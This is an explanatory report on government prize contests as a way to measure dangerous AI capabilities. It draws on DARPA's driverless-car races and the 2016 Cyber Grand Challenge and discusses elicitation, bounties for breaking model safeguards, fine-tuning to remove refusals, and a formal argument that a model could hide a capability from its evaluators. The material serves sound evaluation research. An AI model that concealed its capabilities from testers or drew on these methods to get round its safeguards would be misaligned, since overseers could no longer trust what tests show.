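# Government challenge competitions as a way to find dangerous AI capabilities

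## What challenge competitions and AI capability tests each try to establish

A challenge competition is a contest in which a sponsor sets a task and a scoring rule and rewards whoever does best or first meets the goal. Governments have run such contests for driverless cars, for programs that repair software, and for hundreds of smaller problems. In an AI capability test, a team gives an AI model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. If the tasks stand in for something harmful, the team is looking for a dangerous capability, which is an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, that would cause serious harm if people misused the AI system or lost control of it.

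A single team at an AI company, a government institute or a contractor usually runs an AI capability test in-house. Governments increasingly want the results. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced US models can hack, days after the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced this did not immediately give the metrics or explain how the government would report results. A test's value depends on such details and on how hard the testers try to make the model succeed.

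### Why a tester wants an upper bound

Someone who tests a model for danger wants to know the most it could do in the hands of a capable and determined user. That is an upper bound, a level of performance the model will not exceed whatever its users try. But tests supply a lower bound. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, that shows it can do so, but if it fails fifty times, another attempt with better instructions or more computing time might still succeed.

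The asymmetry arises because a model's capability on a task is defined here as its best performance across every method an attacker has the resources to use. Testers try only a few of those methods, so the best performance they measure can fall below the model's capability but cannot exceed it. Luck can inflate a single score, which is one reason testers repeat their runs, but repeating a method does not show how the model would perform with methods nobody tried.

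This gap matters because decisions can depend on test results. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes "if-then commitments", under which AI developers agree to take some step, such as pausing training, once a model crosses a capability threshold. If the test underestimates the model, the developer won't take the step. The funder's call for research proposals therefore asks for "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". A bound that holds only up to a stated budget is weaker than one that holds at any budget, but testers can hope to establish it.

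*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect this to be difficult. In its mathematical model, a system that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can also behave exactly like a system that lacks the capability being tested. A safety argument based on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the system is cooperating. Testing such a system harder does not change this limit, but changing the evaluator can. This is mildly encouraging for challenge competitions, which bring in many evaluators, though the extra evaluators would add nothing if they all made the same distinctions.

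### What a tester can vary

A model can also score low because of weak elicitation rather than deliberate failure. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

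The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can ask the model to plan or to split the task into parts. They can also give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best. It takes more work to build the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on the same general-assistant tasks, which require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and the gap falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The simplest harness also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may have affected the result. For GPT-5.5,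 the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the data went against this prediction, so testers cannot count on harness effects shrinking as models improve.

The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, is a measure of the computing used. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised it far beyond the usual limits on seven sets of tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 points on average, although the experiment used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. The benefit of more computing can therefore be large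 or almost zero, and testers can find out which only by running the test with a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues' hacking results bear most directly on danger. The tasks were 71 puzzles of the kind used in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, where solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string, the flag, that proves success. When the ten models reached the cap of 50 million tokens, all of their scores were still rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget, so the experiment doesn't show where any of them would have levelled off. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test that keeps the same modest budget year after year may understate each new generation by more than the last. The researchers also deliberately used simple, general methods, without tuning a harness to each task, so even the highest scores are a lower bound on what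 the models can do.

Further training changes the model itself. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, as a malicious user might. One kind of training removed its refusals. Another also built up its skill in dangerous fields, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful attempts. In cybersecurity, the researchers also looked briefly at changing the harness and at training on worked examples, and found both minimally effective. Harness changes that greatly improved one model's score on assistant tasks did little for another model on hacking, and testers have no general ranking of methods to help them decide when to stop.

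Testers may also mistake a refusal for an inability if they work only with a model that has safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving harmful help even when it is able to. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) warns of this mistake and asks developers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

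The Code calls for testers to push at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Its provisions on protecting the developer's own systems describe the outside attackers to plan for as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The two figures serve different purposes, but comparing them shows how an in-house team can follow the recommended practice and still put in less effort than a serious adversary would. A score is hard to interpret without a description of the effort behind it, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a score reported that way "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

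### How a challenge competition works

A contest is one way to buy more effort. The sponsor publishes a goal and a scoring rule, opens entry to anyone who meets the conditions, and pays those who succeed. Under a research contract, an agency picks a team and pays for its work whether or not it succeeds, whereas in a contest many teams may spend their own time and money on rival approaches and the agency pays only one or a few of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that prizes let agencies set more ambitious goals because entrants carry the risk of failure. Contests appeal to testers because the sponsor sees the best of many independent attempts, and weak elicitation lowers the best result a test finds.

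In the United States this arrangement has two main legal foundations. The older one dates from October 1999, when Congress authorised the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to award cash prizes. Congress later extended the power across the Defense Department. Under the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, the prize can now also be a procurement contract. A senior official must approve any contest that awards more than $1 million in cash.

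Section 105 of the *America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010*, which became law in January 2011, gave federal agencies in general a similar power. Under its provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, an agency must advertise widely and publish the subject, the entry rules, the prize and the basis for choosing a winner. It must have the prize money in hand or in written commitments before it announces the contest. Entrants must accept the risks of taking part and waive most claims against the government. Only US citizens, permanent residents and US-based organisations can win cash. The head of the agency must approve awards above $1 million, and a purse above $50 million requires 30 days' notice to Congress.

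Both laws refer to stimulating innovation or recognising achievement, and neither mentions measuring a danger. Congress has nonetheless treated evaluation as a proper use of prizes. In December 2023, it ordered a contest under the Defense Department's authority to evaluate tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content.

Prizes remain a small part of federal science. CSET counted 814 federal contests from 2010 to 2020, with about $243 million in prize money, or roughly $300,000 each. Federal spending on research and development over the same period exceeded $1.3 trillion. The prize figures exclude staff and infrastructure, so the contests cost more than that in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* reports that experts see prizes as an alternative tool, not a replacement for grants and contracts. By CSET's count, AI and cybersecurity contests grew from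 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020 to 27 worth about $36 million in 2024. The Defense Department sponsored 19 of the 2024 contests and supplied nearly $33 million of the money.

CSET holds that even a failed contest sets a benchmark for later efforts. That is reasonable for an agency seeking a new tool. An agency looking for danger has more reason to worry about a null result, in which no contestant reaches the goal, because it could mean either that the task is beyond the technology or that the prize was too small to attract the people who could have done it.

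### What teams can build, what a model can do, and whether safeguards hold

The meaning of a contest result depends on what the sponsor fixes and what it leaves to the entrants. If entrants may combine any models and software they like, the contest measures what teams can build. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, for example, entrants built programs to find and repair software flaws. A sponsor can instead name one model and offer an elicitation bounty, which pays anyone who gets that model to reach a stated level of performance on a task, or whoever gets it to the highest level. This kind of contest measures what the model can do when others try to draw out its abilities. A sponsor can also provide a model with its safeguards switched on and pay people to get forbidden help from it, which tests whether the safeguards hold.

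A model's capability and its safeguards can vary independently. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, scores hazardous knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of answers separately, on the grounds that none can substitute for the others. One model may know dangerous facts but refuse to share them, while another may refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions in the few cases where it complies.

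Suppose a contest sets ten hacking puzzles and the best entrant scores seven.

- **Teams build their own systems.** Some team has made a system that solves seven puzzles. Its own code may have done much of the work, so the score cannot be credited to any one AI model, though it is a fair guide to what a well-organised group could field.
- **Every entrant gets the same model, with safeguards removed.** The model can solve at least seven, provided the rules kept entrants from solving the puzzles themselves.
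- **Every entrant gets a protected model that should refuse all ten.** The safeguards failed on seven. On the other three, the refusals may have held, or the model may have given way and then proved unable to solve the puzzle.

A best score of zero would suggest that the safeguards work, at least against these entrants, but it would provide almost no evidence about the model's underlying capability.

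The case for using contests to look for dangerous capabilities depends on whether they find capabilities that in-house tests miss, and on how prizes distort the measurement. Open entry brings in more people and more methods, but an in-house team may have things outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards or the means to train it further. Entrants work toward whatever the scoring rule rewards, which may poorly match the danger the sponsor is concerned about.

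A sponsor also needs a way to keep dangerous results from doing harm, because a successful entrant may have a working method for something harmful. The general prize law bars the government from taking any interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. Under the same law, the government is not responsible for whether entrants comply with export-control and nonproliferation rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could themselves be sensitive to share.

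## The DARPA Grand Challenges for driverless cars and the Ansari XPRIZE

DARPA's first large prize contest was a race between driverless vehicles. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but by 2002 more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, provided it finished in less than ten hours.

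Teams learned the exact route only two or three hours before the start, when DARPA gave them a disc listing more than 2,500 map points, along with speed limits and the permitted corridor. Carnegie Mellon University's team had 14 people refine the route by hand in that time. Once a vehicle started, its team could not intervene, and officials followed it with an emergency stop switch.

DARPA ran a second desert race in 2005 and doubled the prize. In 2007 it moved the contest to the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California, where the vehicles had to merge, park and take turns at intersections in traffic with other driverless vehicles and cars driven by professionals.

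| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 March | 8 October | 3 November |
| Course | 142 miles, desert | 132 miles, desert | about 52 miles, streets |
| First prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 h 53 min 8 s | just over 4 hours |

Most of the figures for the desert races come from DARPA's (2006) report to Congress. Accounts differ slightly. The report rounds the best distance in 2004 to 7 miles, while a DARPA anniversary article (2014) gives 7.5. For 2005, *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning team's description of its vehicle, gives a time 50 seconds longer than the official one. Five vehicles finished that year, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Officials stopped the fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, at sunset, and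 it completed the course the next day.

### What the 2004 failure showed

The first race went badly. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, eight vehicles got past the starting gate, and the three leaders stopped at 7.4, 6.7 and 6 miles. Driverless vehicles surpassed this result within 19 months, so it was not a reliable upper bound on what the technology could do.

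Carnegie Mellon's Humvee, Sandstorm, went farthest in the 2004 Grand Challenge. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) records that it hit three fence posts and a boulder on the way. According to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), the vehicle tore off its front fender, lost its sensors and continued on satellite positioning alone. It then left the course and got stuck on a rock, where rubber from its tyres caught fire. In 2005 Sandstorm drove all 132 miles of the course and finished second.

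Much stayed the same between the 2004 and 2005 races. Before each one, DARPA told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the whole course. In 2004, Sandstorm carried laser range finders, radar and cameras. The 2005 winner, Stanford University's Stanley, was a production Volkswagen with laser range finders and a camera on its roof and six Pentium computers in the boot. All the vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically capable of finishing, and DARPA concluded that it had been largely "a software race".

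The software, the amount of testing and the people had all changed. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new. Stanford's team, the eventual winner, formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, so the 2004 result could not have reflected its abilities. DARPA also chose its starters more carefully. Carnegie Mellon's engineers say their team was the only one to meet the original qualifying standard in 2004, yet 15 vehicles started. In 2005 the agency screened videos, visited 118 teams and put 43 of them through eight days of trials before picking 23.

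The course also changed between the two races, which complicates the comparison. A DARPA manager told Route Fifty that the 2004 route became much harder after the first five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback, and the leaders all stopped soon after that point. The 2005 route started on a dry lake bed, and its worst stretch, a narrow mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side, came at the end. Twenty-one of the 23 starters covered at least 8 miles in 2005. The easier opening may explain some of that gain, but the five finishers also got through the pass.

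Stanford's test records help explain why the turnaround seemed so abrupt. Thrun and colleagues tracked the average distance Stanley drove between failures that required a human to take over. It was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005, and the car then drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying trials without any such failure. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, with an average of *m* miles between them, the chance of driving *L* miles without one is e^(−*L*/*m*). On a 132-mile course, an average gap of 20 miles gives about one chance in 700 of finishing, whereas a gap of 418 miles would give about 73 in 100. These numbers are rough because real failures bunch together on difficult ground. But they suggest that Stanley was still almost certain to fail after improving twentyfold in seven months, and then became likely to finish within another three.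 A sponsor who recorded only whether it finished would have seen no progress until the end.

The 2004 race showed that no entrant had a vehicle that could complete that course on that day. It gave little evidence of what a new team could do with similar parts and a year of testing, and 15 attempts on a single course would give a poor statistical bound anyway. Testers of AI models face a similar problem when they score a model soon after its release, before others have had time to build better harnesses for it.

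DARPA announced a second race the day after the first one failed. Its *Rules* for 2004 had already promised to repeat the contest roughly every year until someone won or the legal authority for the prize ran out. Officials also had better evidence of progress than the distances the vehicles covered. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), the paper on the vehicle that won in 2007, reports that the leading vehicles had sustained high off-road speeds that no one had demonstrated before.

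### The Ansari XPRIZE and the money a prize draws in

Private donors funded the Ansari XPRIZE, the best-known contest of the same period. The XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit, offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to fly a reusable three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered. SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan's company Scaled Composites built with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won by reaching about 103 kilometres on 29 September 2004 and 112 kilometres on 4 October.

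The foundation estimates that the teams spent more than $100 million in total, over ten times the purse. If the 26 teams had been equally matched, each one's expected winnings would have been about $385,000, but average spending was at least $3.8 million. Even though every team bears its own costs and only the winner collects, teams that cared only about the cash and judged their odds correctly would not together have spent more than the purse. The extra spending must have come from overconfidence or from a desire for other rewards, such as publicity, a product to sell or the satisfaction of going to space. Allen alone spent more than $20 million, so he plainly wanted something besides his share of the $10 million.

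The hundred million dollars is therefore weak evidence of the prize's effect. A backer with other motives might have paid for the same project without a contest, perhaps later or less urgently.

The case is somewhat better for the desert races. The government gave the teams no research funding in 2004 or 2005, so they found sponsors. Carnegie Mellon's 2004 report names more than 40 donors, including Boeing, Intel and Caterpillar. DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen entrants for the first race and received 106 applications. Stanford's team formed after that race with the stated goal of finishing the next one. The 2005 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, who gave up much of their own time. Most of them probably would not have been building desert robots that year without the race.

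It is unclear whether the prize increased total spending on robotics. Volkswagen and General Motors had commercial reasons to work on self-driving cars, and no one can observe what would have happened without the prize. Ten years after the first race, DARPA acknowledged that the effects were not easy to quantify. But a sponsor who wants to learn what capable people can achieve benefits nearly as much from redirected effort as from new money, because it mainly needs them to work hard on its problem.

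The DARPA races also cost the public more than the prize money. DARPA spent about $7.8 million staging the 2005 race, on top of the $2 million prize, and used more than 200 staff in the final two weeks. In 2007 it also paid some teams, including the eventual winner, through research contracts.

### What a finish line records and what it leaves out

Anyone can check whether a competitor has reached a finish line. Spectators could see that Stanley had driven itself back to Primm even if they did not understand the car's software or trust DARPA's opinion of it.

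That advantage shrinks once the sponsor cares about how a contestant reaches the goal. In 2007 the vehicles had to obey traffic law, and Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 DARPA officials judging them with the California driver's handbook in hand. The officials spent the night reviewing data on infractions and running times before naming Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, the winner. DARPA's own accounts disagree about which car crossed the line first. An archived DARPA page has Stanford's car ahead by a minute, while the current one has Boss ahead by 19 minutes.

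Later XPRIZE work on AI relied less on objective measures such as finishing times. In the $5 million IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, which ended in 2021, each team chose its own problem and a panel of judges compared the results. The top award went to Zzapp Malaria, whose software helps plan campaigns against malaria. Judges can assess a project's usefulness, which a finishing time doesn't measure, but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

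Even an undisputed finish can conceal faults during the run. Stanley completed the 2005 race in under seven hours, but its laser data stalled 17 times, and the car swerved around obstacles that did not exist and once drove briefly along the bank beside the road. Three of the six finishers in 2007 needed some human help, and Boss made two mistaken U-turns that added 2 miles to its drive, according to Urmson and colleagues. SpaceShipOne rolled repeatedly during the first of its two winning flights, which still counted in full, and it never flew again after the second. One or two successes prove that something is possible, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how often it would work.

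Performance away from the course is even harder to infer. The desert races had no moving obstacles, because officials paused a slower vehicle whenever a faster one came up behind it. Stanley could not have coped with traffic or told tall grass from rocks. The 2007 course added traffic but had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper queues. Urmson and colleagues, the 2007 winners, listed these gaps and wrote that engineers did not yet know how to validate such complex systems before deployment.

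DARPA got some of the missing detail from its qualifying rounds. At the 2005 trials, each team got at least three attempts at a 2.5-mile course with a tunnel, a narrow gate and a steep hill. Twenty-three of the 43 teams finished at least one run, and five finished all three. DARPA found that performance in these trials correlated closely with performance in the race, and that scores from the earlier videos and site visits also predicted it. A sponsor that keeps graded results like these can see ability growing before anyone reaches the goal.

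### Creating a capability and finding one

DARPA held the races to create a capability. Its stated goals for 2005 were to speed up development of the technology, demonstrate it at speeds and distances useful to the military, and attract people who had never worked with the Defense Department. The agency also valued being able to compare many competing designs directly, but this was a by-product. Later contests, such as the Cyber Grand Challenge for automated network defence, also aimed to advance technology.

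A contest to find dangerous capabilities tests a model that already exists, so a null result can do more harm than it did in DARPA's contest. When no vehicle finished the course in 2004, DARPA could double the prize and wait, and the worst consequence was a delay in developing driverless supply trucks. If a government runs a contest to see whether a model can break into power companies' networks and nobody succeeds, officials may let its developer release it. If the task later proved possible, as driving the DARPA course did in 2005, officials would learn of their mistake from an attack.

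Success also meant something different for DARPA than it would in a competition to find dangerous AI capabilities, because DARPA wanted the winning methods to spread. It required every 2005 team to submit a technical paper and made all the papers public. That December, it displayed the five finishing vehicles in the Pentagon's inner courtyard.

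## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

In October 2013 DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest meant to advance automated hacking as its earlier races had advanced driverless vehicles. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and repairs software flaws without human help. The systems would compete in an all-machine capture-the-flag tournament, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 for the top three. Human experts had played such games for more than 20 years, most famously at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

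### From a hundred teams to seven machines

More than 100 teams registered. DARPA paid seven of them to develop their systems, and the rest covered their own costs. In the qualifying round, every system received the same 130 or so unfamiliar programs. Systems earned points for crashing a program and for returning a repaired version that still worked and ran nearly as fast.

*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its repairs slowed the software too much. DARPA wanted defenders, so it could do without that entrant, but a sponsor looking for dangerous attackers would have wanted to test it further. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues belonged to Shellphish, a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, that built its qualifying entry in two and a half weeks. The entry crashed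 42 programs and qualified for the final. DARPA gave self-funded finalists $750,000 each to prepare.

The seven finalists competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, before an audience of 5,000. The teams could not intervene once play began. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, supplied by DARPA.

### How the scoring worked

The final lasted 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. DARPA introduced 82 sets of software over the day, with up to 30 in play at once, and kept each for at least ten rounds. Every machine received an identical copy of each program and had to keep it running for simulated customers. A machine could install a repaired version, filter incoming traffic, or submit a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that proves a flaw is real by making the program fail. The organisers then ran that input against the other six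 machines' copies.

Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, set out the scoring rule. For each program in each round, a machine earned

points = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a repair broke the program or made it slow or bulky. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the machine's copy during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *x*/6, where *x* was the number of rivals whose copies the machine broke into. The table shows four possible outcomes for one program in one round.

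| Outcome | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does nothing, and no rival breaks in | 100 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Machine does nothing, and a rival breaks in | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Repaired copy runs slightly slowly but holds, and the machine breaks into two rivals | 95 | 2 | 1.33 | 253 |
| Machine is installing a repair | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The rule in the last row meant that a repair could lower a machine's score. Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds and the repair is perfect. A machine that installs the repair scores 9 × 200 = 1,800 points. A machine that leaves the program alone scores 2,000, minus 100 for every round in which a rival breaks in. Repairing therefore gives a higher score only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during more than two of the ten rounds, which the machine had to predict.

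Each system also had to guess how many points it would lose if a repair made a program slower. DARPA allowed 5% extra running time and memory without penalty, but it kept the formula for larger increases secret so that teams could not tune their systems to it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues thought this secrecy made sense in a game between people, who can adapt once play starts, but much less sense in one between machines that nobody could adjust.

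### A harmless target

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest and described as "incompatible with any other software in the world". Ordinary programs use system calls to have the operating system do things such as open a file or start another program. Linux offers more than 300 of these calls. DECREE had seven, with which a program could send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory, get random numbers and stop. It had no files, and Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* notes that it also had no threads or shared memory.

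DARPA also chose a harmless way to prove a break-in. A machine could either make the target program crash at an agreed address, with an agreed number in one of the processor's registers, or read a secret value, the flag, from a protected part of the program's memory. Both require the kind of control over a program that an attacker wants, but the machine did not have to run its own code on the target or do anything with the access. A successful attack from the final was therefore an input that broke one invented program on a system nobody uses, so DARPA could safely publish all the code the machines had produced.

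This precaution applied to the attacks themselves but not to the skill of producing them. Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish, which could also attack Linux programs that used only a few system calls. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study in which Brumley's group ran Mayhem, the winning system, on all 37,391 programs available for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 attacks that would open a command line on the target computer, at a computing cost of about $21 each. A harmless stand-in makes a contest safe to run and its records safe to share, but someone still has to decide who may have the winning system.

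The contest sacrificed some realism. Most of the programs were small, used no outside libraries and had few of the complications that compilers add to commercial software. Team Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. Walker, the DARPA programme manager who ran the contest, agreed that the task was easier than real work. In the U.S. Department of Defense's account, *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, he said the bugs the machines had found were impressive but less complex than real ones, and he compared the machines to Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race but couldn't handle traffic.

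### Guarding the contest

DARPA invited some of the world's best hackers to upload software to its computers, with millions of dollars at stake. An entrant might have found it easier to break into the scoring system than to win fairly. *CGC Monitor*, a 2018 talk by Thompson and Vidas, described how the organisers prepared for this risk.

The organisers launched every attack themselves, so no machine could attack another directly. An air gap separated the competition network from the outside world, and a robot arm carried results out on optical discs. Anyone who could predict the random numbers used in the competition might predict parts of the game, so DARPA mixed contributions from all the teams with its own to ensure that nobody, including DARPA, controlled the numbers.

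Thompson built a complete simulation of the contest's computers, which ran on 32 servers during the final. His team ran the entrants' attacks, repaired programs and traffic filters in it and watched the simulated operating system for signs of tampering, such as changes to user privileges, changes to the tables that control access to memory, and code running when it should not have been. They found no attempt to subvert the contest.

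One of Mechanical Phish's defences accidentally disrupted the organisers' display system. Its designers had hidden an instruction in its repaired programs that would freeze a popular tool for analysing software, to stop rivals from studying the repairs. The rules allowed this. The display system relied on the same tool, and it froze when it tried to show an attack on one of those programs.

After the final, analysts also used the simulator to run the recorded attacks backwards, from the moment of failure to the faulty code. They did this because a successful attack shows that a flaw exists but not what it is. Thompson observed that a machine could exploit a bug without in any sense understanding it. The machines' repairs didn't help identify the flaws either, because they were generic protections that left the underlying mistakes in place. The analysts also wanted to check whether the machines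 had used the flaws that the programs' writers had planted or had found others.

### The result

ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company founded by Brumley and other Carnegie Mellon University researchers, won with Mayhem. DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning and took two more days to verify the third (DARPA, 2016).

| Machine | Team | Points | Flags captured | Programs broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
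| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 187 | 11 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 214 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 265 | 6 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 392 | 9 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 22 | 2 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 210 | 6 |

The figures come from Team Shellphish's analysis of the contest data. The order of finish had little to do with the number of successful attacks. Mayhem captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds, broke down halfway through the contest, and was offline for most of the second half. It still won, because a machine that did nothing collected 200 points a round for every program that nobody attacked.

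Team Shellphish calculated that a machine that connected to the game and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and finished third, just ahead of the team's own machine, Mechanical Phish, the most successful attacker in the field. This estimate assumes that no team held back an attack because its rivals had already repaired the flaw. Shellphish had expected rivals to break into about 70% of the programs, so it had Mechanical Phish repair every program it could. Rivals broke into only about a quarter, and the team lost around 17,000 points to downtime from the repairs. The team also calculated that Mechanical Phish would have come first if it had repaired only the programs it had already learned to attack.

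Even the measurement of availability was unreliable. Identical, unrepaired copies of the programs should have earned every team the same score, yet the teams' averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points. Team Shellphish calculated that this difference could have changed any placing except first.

The ranking was defensible for DARPA, since a network's owner wants a defender that keeps services running and leaves sound software alone. But it was close to useless as a measure of attacking ability, for which the flag counts are a much better guide. Thompson and Vidas count about 20 programs, out of 82, that at least one machine broke into. The best single machine broke into 15, so a sponsor who had hired only that team would have missed about a quarter of the programs the field could break into.

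Twenty was only a lower bound, because Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 of them into working attacks. A stray line of test code caused part of this shortfall by disabling its attacks on any software made of several programs. A person could have deleted the line in seconds, but the rules barred people from touching the machines.

The seven teams were also less independent than they look. All of them used the same free tool, AFL, for fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing works on large programs but often can't get past a check for a specific input, such as a password. Shellphish and ForAllSecure both combined it with symbolic execution, a slower method that treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find a value that passes the check. Mayhem found 67% of its bugs with fuzzing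 and 33% with symbolic execution. Flaws that neither method could find might have escaped every machine, even if more teams had entered.

### Mayhem against human hackers

DEF CON's organisers had redesigned their tournament that year to match DARPA's format, so that the winning machine could play against people. Mayhem entered the day after winning DARPA's contest. Walker had told reporters that it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last.

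The machine came last of 15 teams at DEF CON, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, a Carnegie Mellon group that Brumley mentored, had 113,555. Brumley reasonably calls the machine competitive, noting that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. But if DEF CON used DARPA's scoring rule as well as its format, an idle machine would again have collected a respectable total, so the scores could understate how far the machine trailed the human teams in skill.

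Brumley credits people with intuition about where to look and the creativity to invent new kinds of attack. Mayhem had precision and brute force. The Carnegie Mellon team once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second by keeping track of more details of the program's state than a person could.

Shellphish, the only group to qualify for both contests, let Mechanical Phish use the interactions of the team's human members with each program as starting points. The machine found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered, and many times it reached flaws it could not have found alone. DARPA banned human help because it wanted to advance automation, but real attackers would not follow that rule. As a test for danger, an all-machine contest therefore understates what people could do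 with the same machine.

In 2016, machines could break into some small, unfamiliar programs within minutes, but the best human teams were still clearly better, even in a format designed for machines. By 2025, the finalists in DARPA's successor contest were using large language models to search more than 54 million lines of code, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. By 2026, AI tools had broken into real companies' systems.

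### From the prize to the Pentagon

The contest led to a military contract for ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem. According to ForAllSecure's *Case Study*, a Senate committee suggested in its 2017 defence spending bill that the Pentagon explore tools like those in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, started Project Voltron to find out whether such tools could uncover unknown flaws in weapon systems. About a year after the final, it gave ForAllSecure a two-year contract, which CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* described as "seven-figure". The work covered Navy ships and aircraft. The unit's catalogue also lists GrammaTech, one of the organisations behind second-placed Xandra, under Voltron.

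A larger deal followed in April 2020. Eversden (2020) reported a five-year contract worth $45 million, with users in the Army, Navy and Air Force, though ForAllSecure (2020) gave the value as "up to" $45 million. That maximum was more than 22 times the first prize.

The money is fair evidence that the contest helped build a capability as well as measure one. Brumley told CyberScoop that the final was probably the first time the Defense Department had seen autonomy in cybersecurity. Inside Defense reported the Defense Innovation Unit's claim that Voltron's tools could find unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes. At least one contest system besides Mayhem was also put to practical use. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company that entered the contest but missed the final, went on to use its own system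 in commercial code audits.

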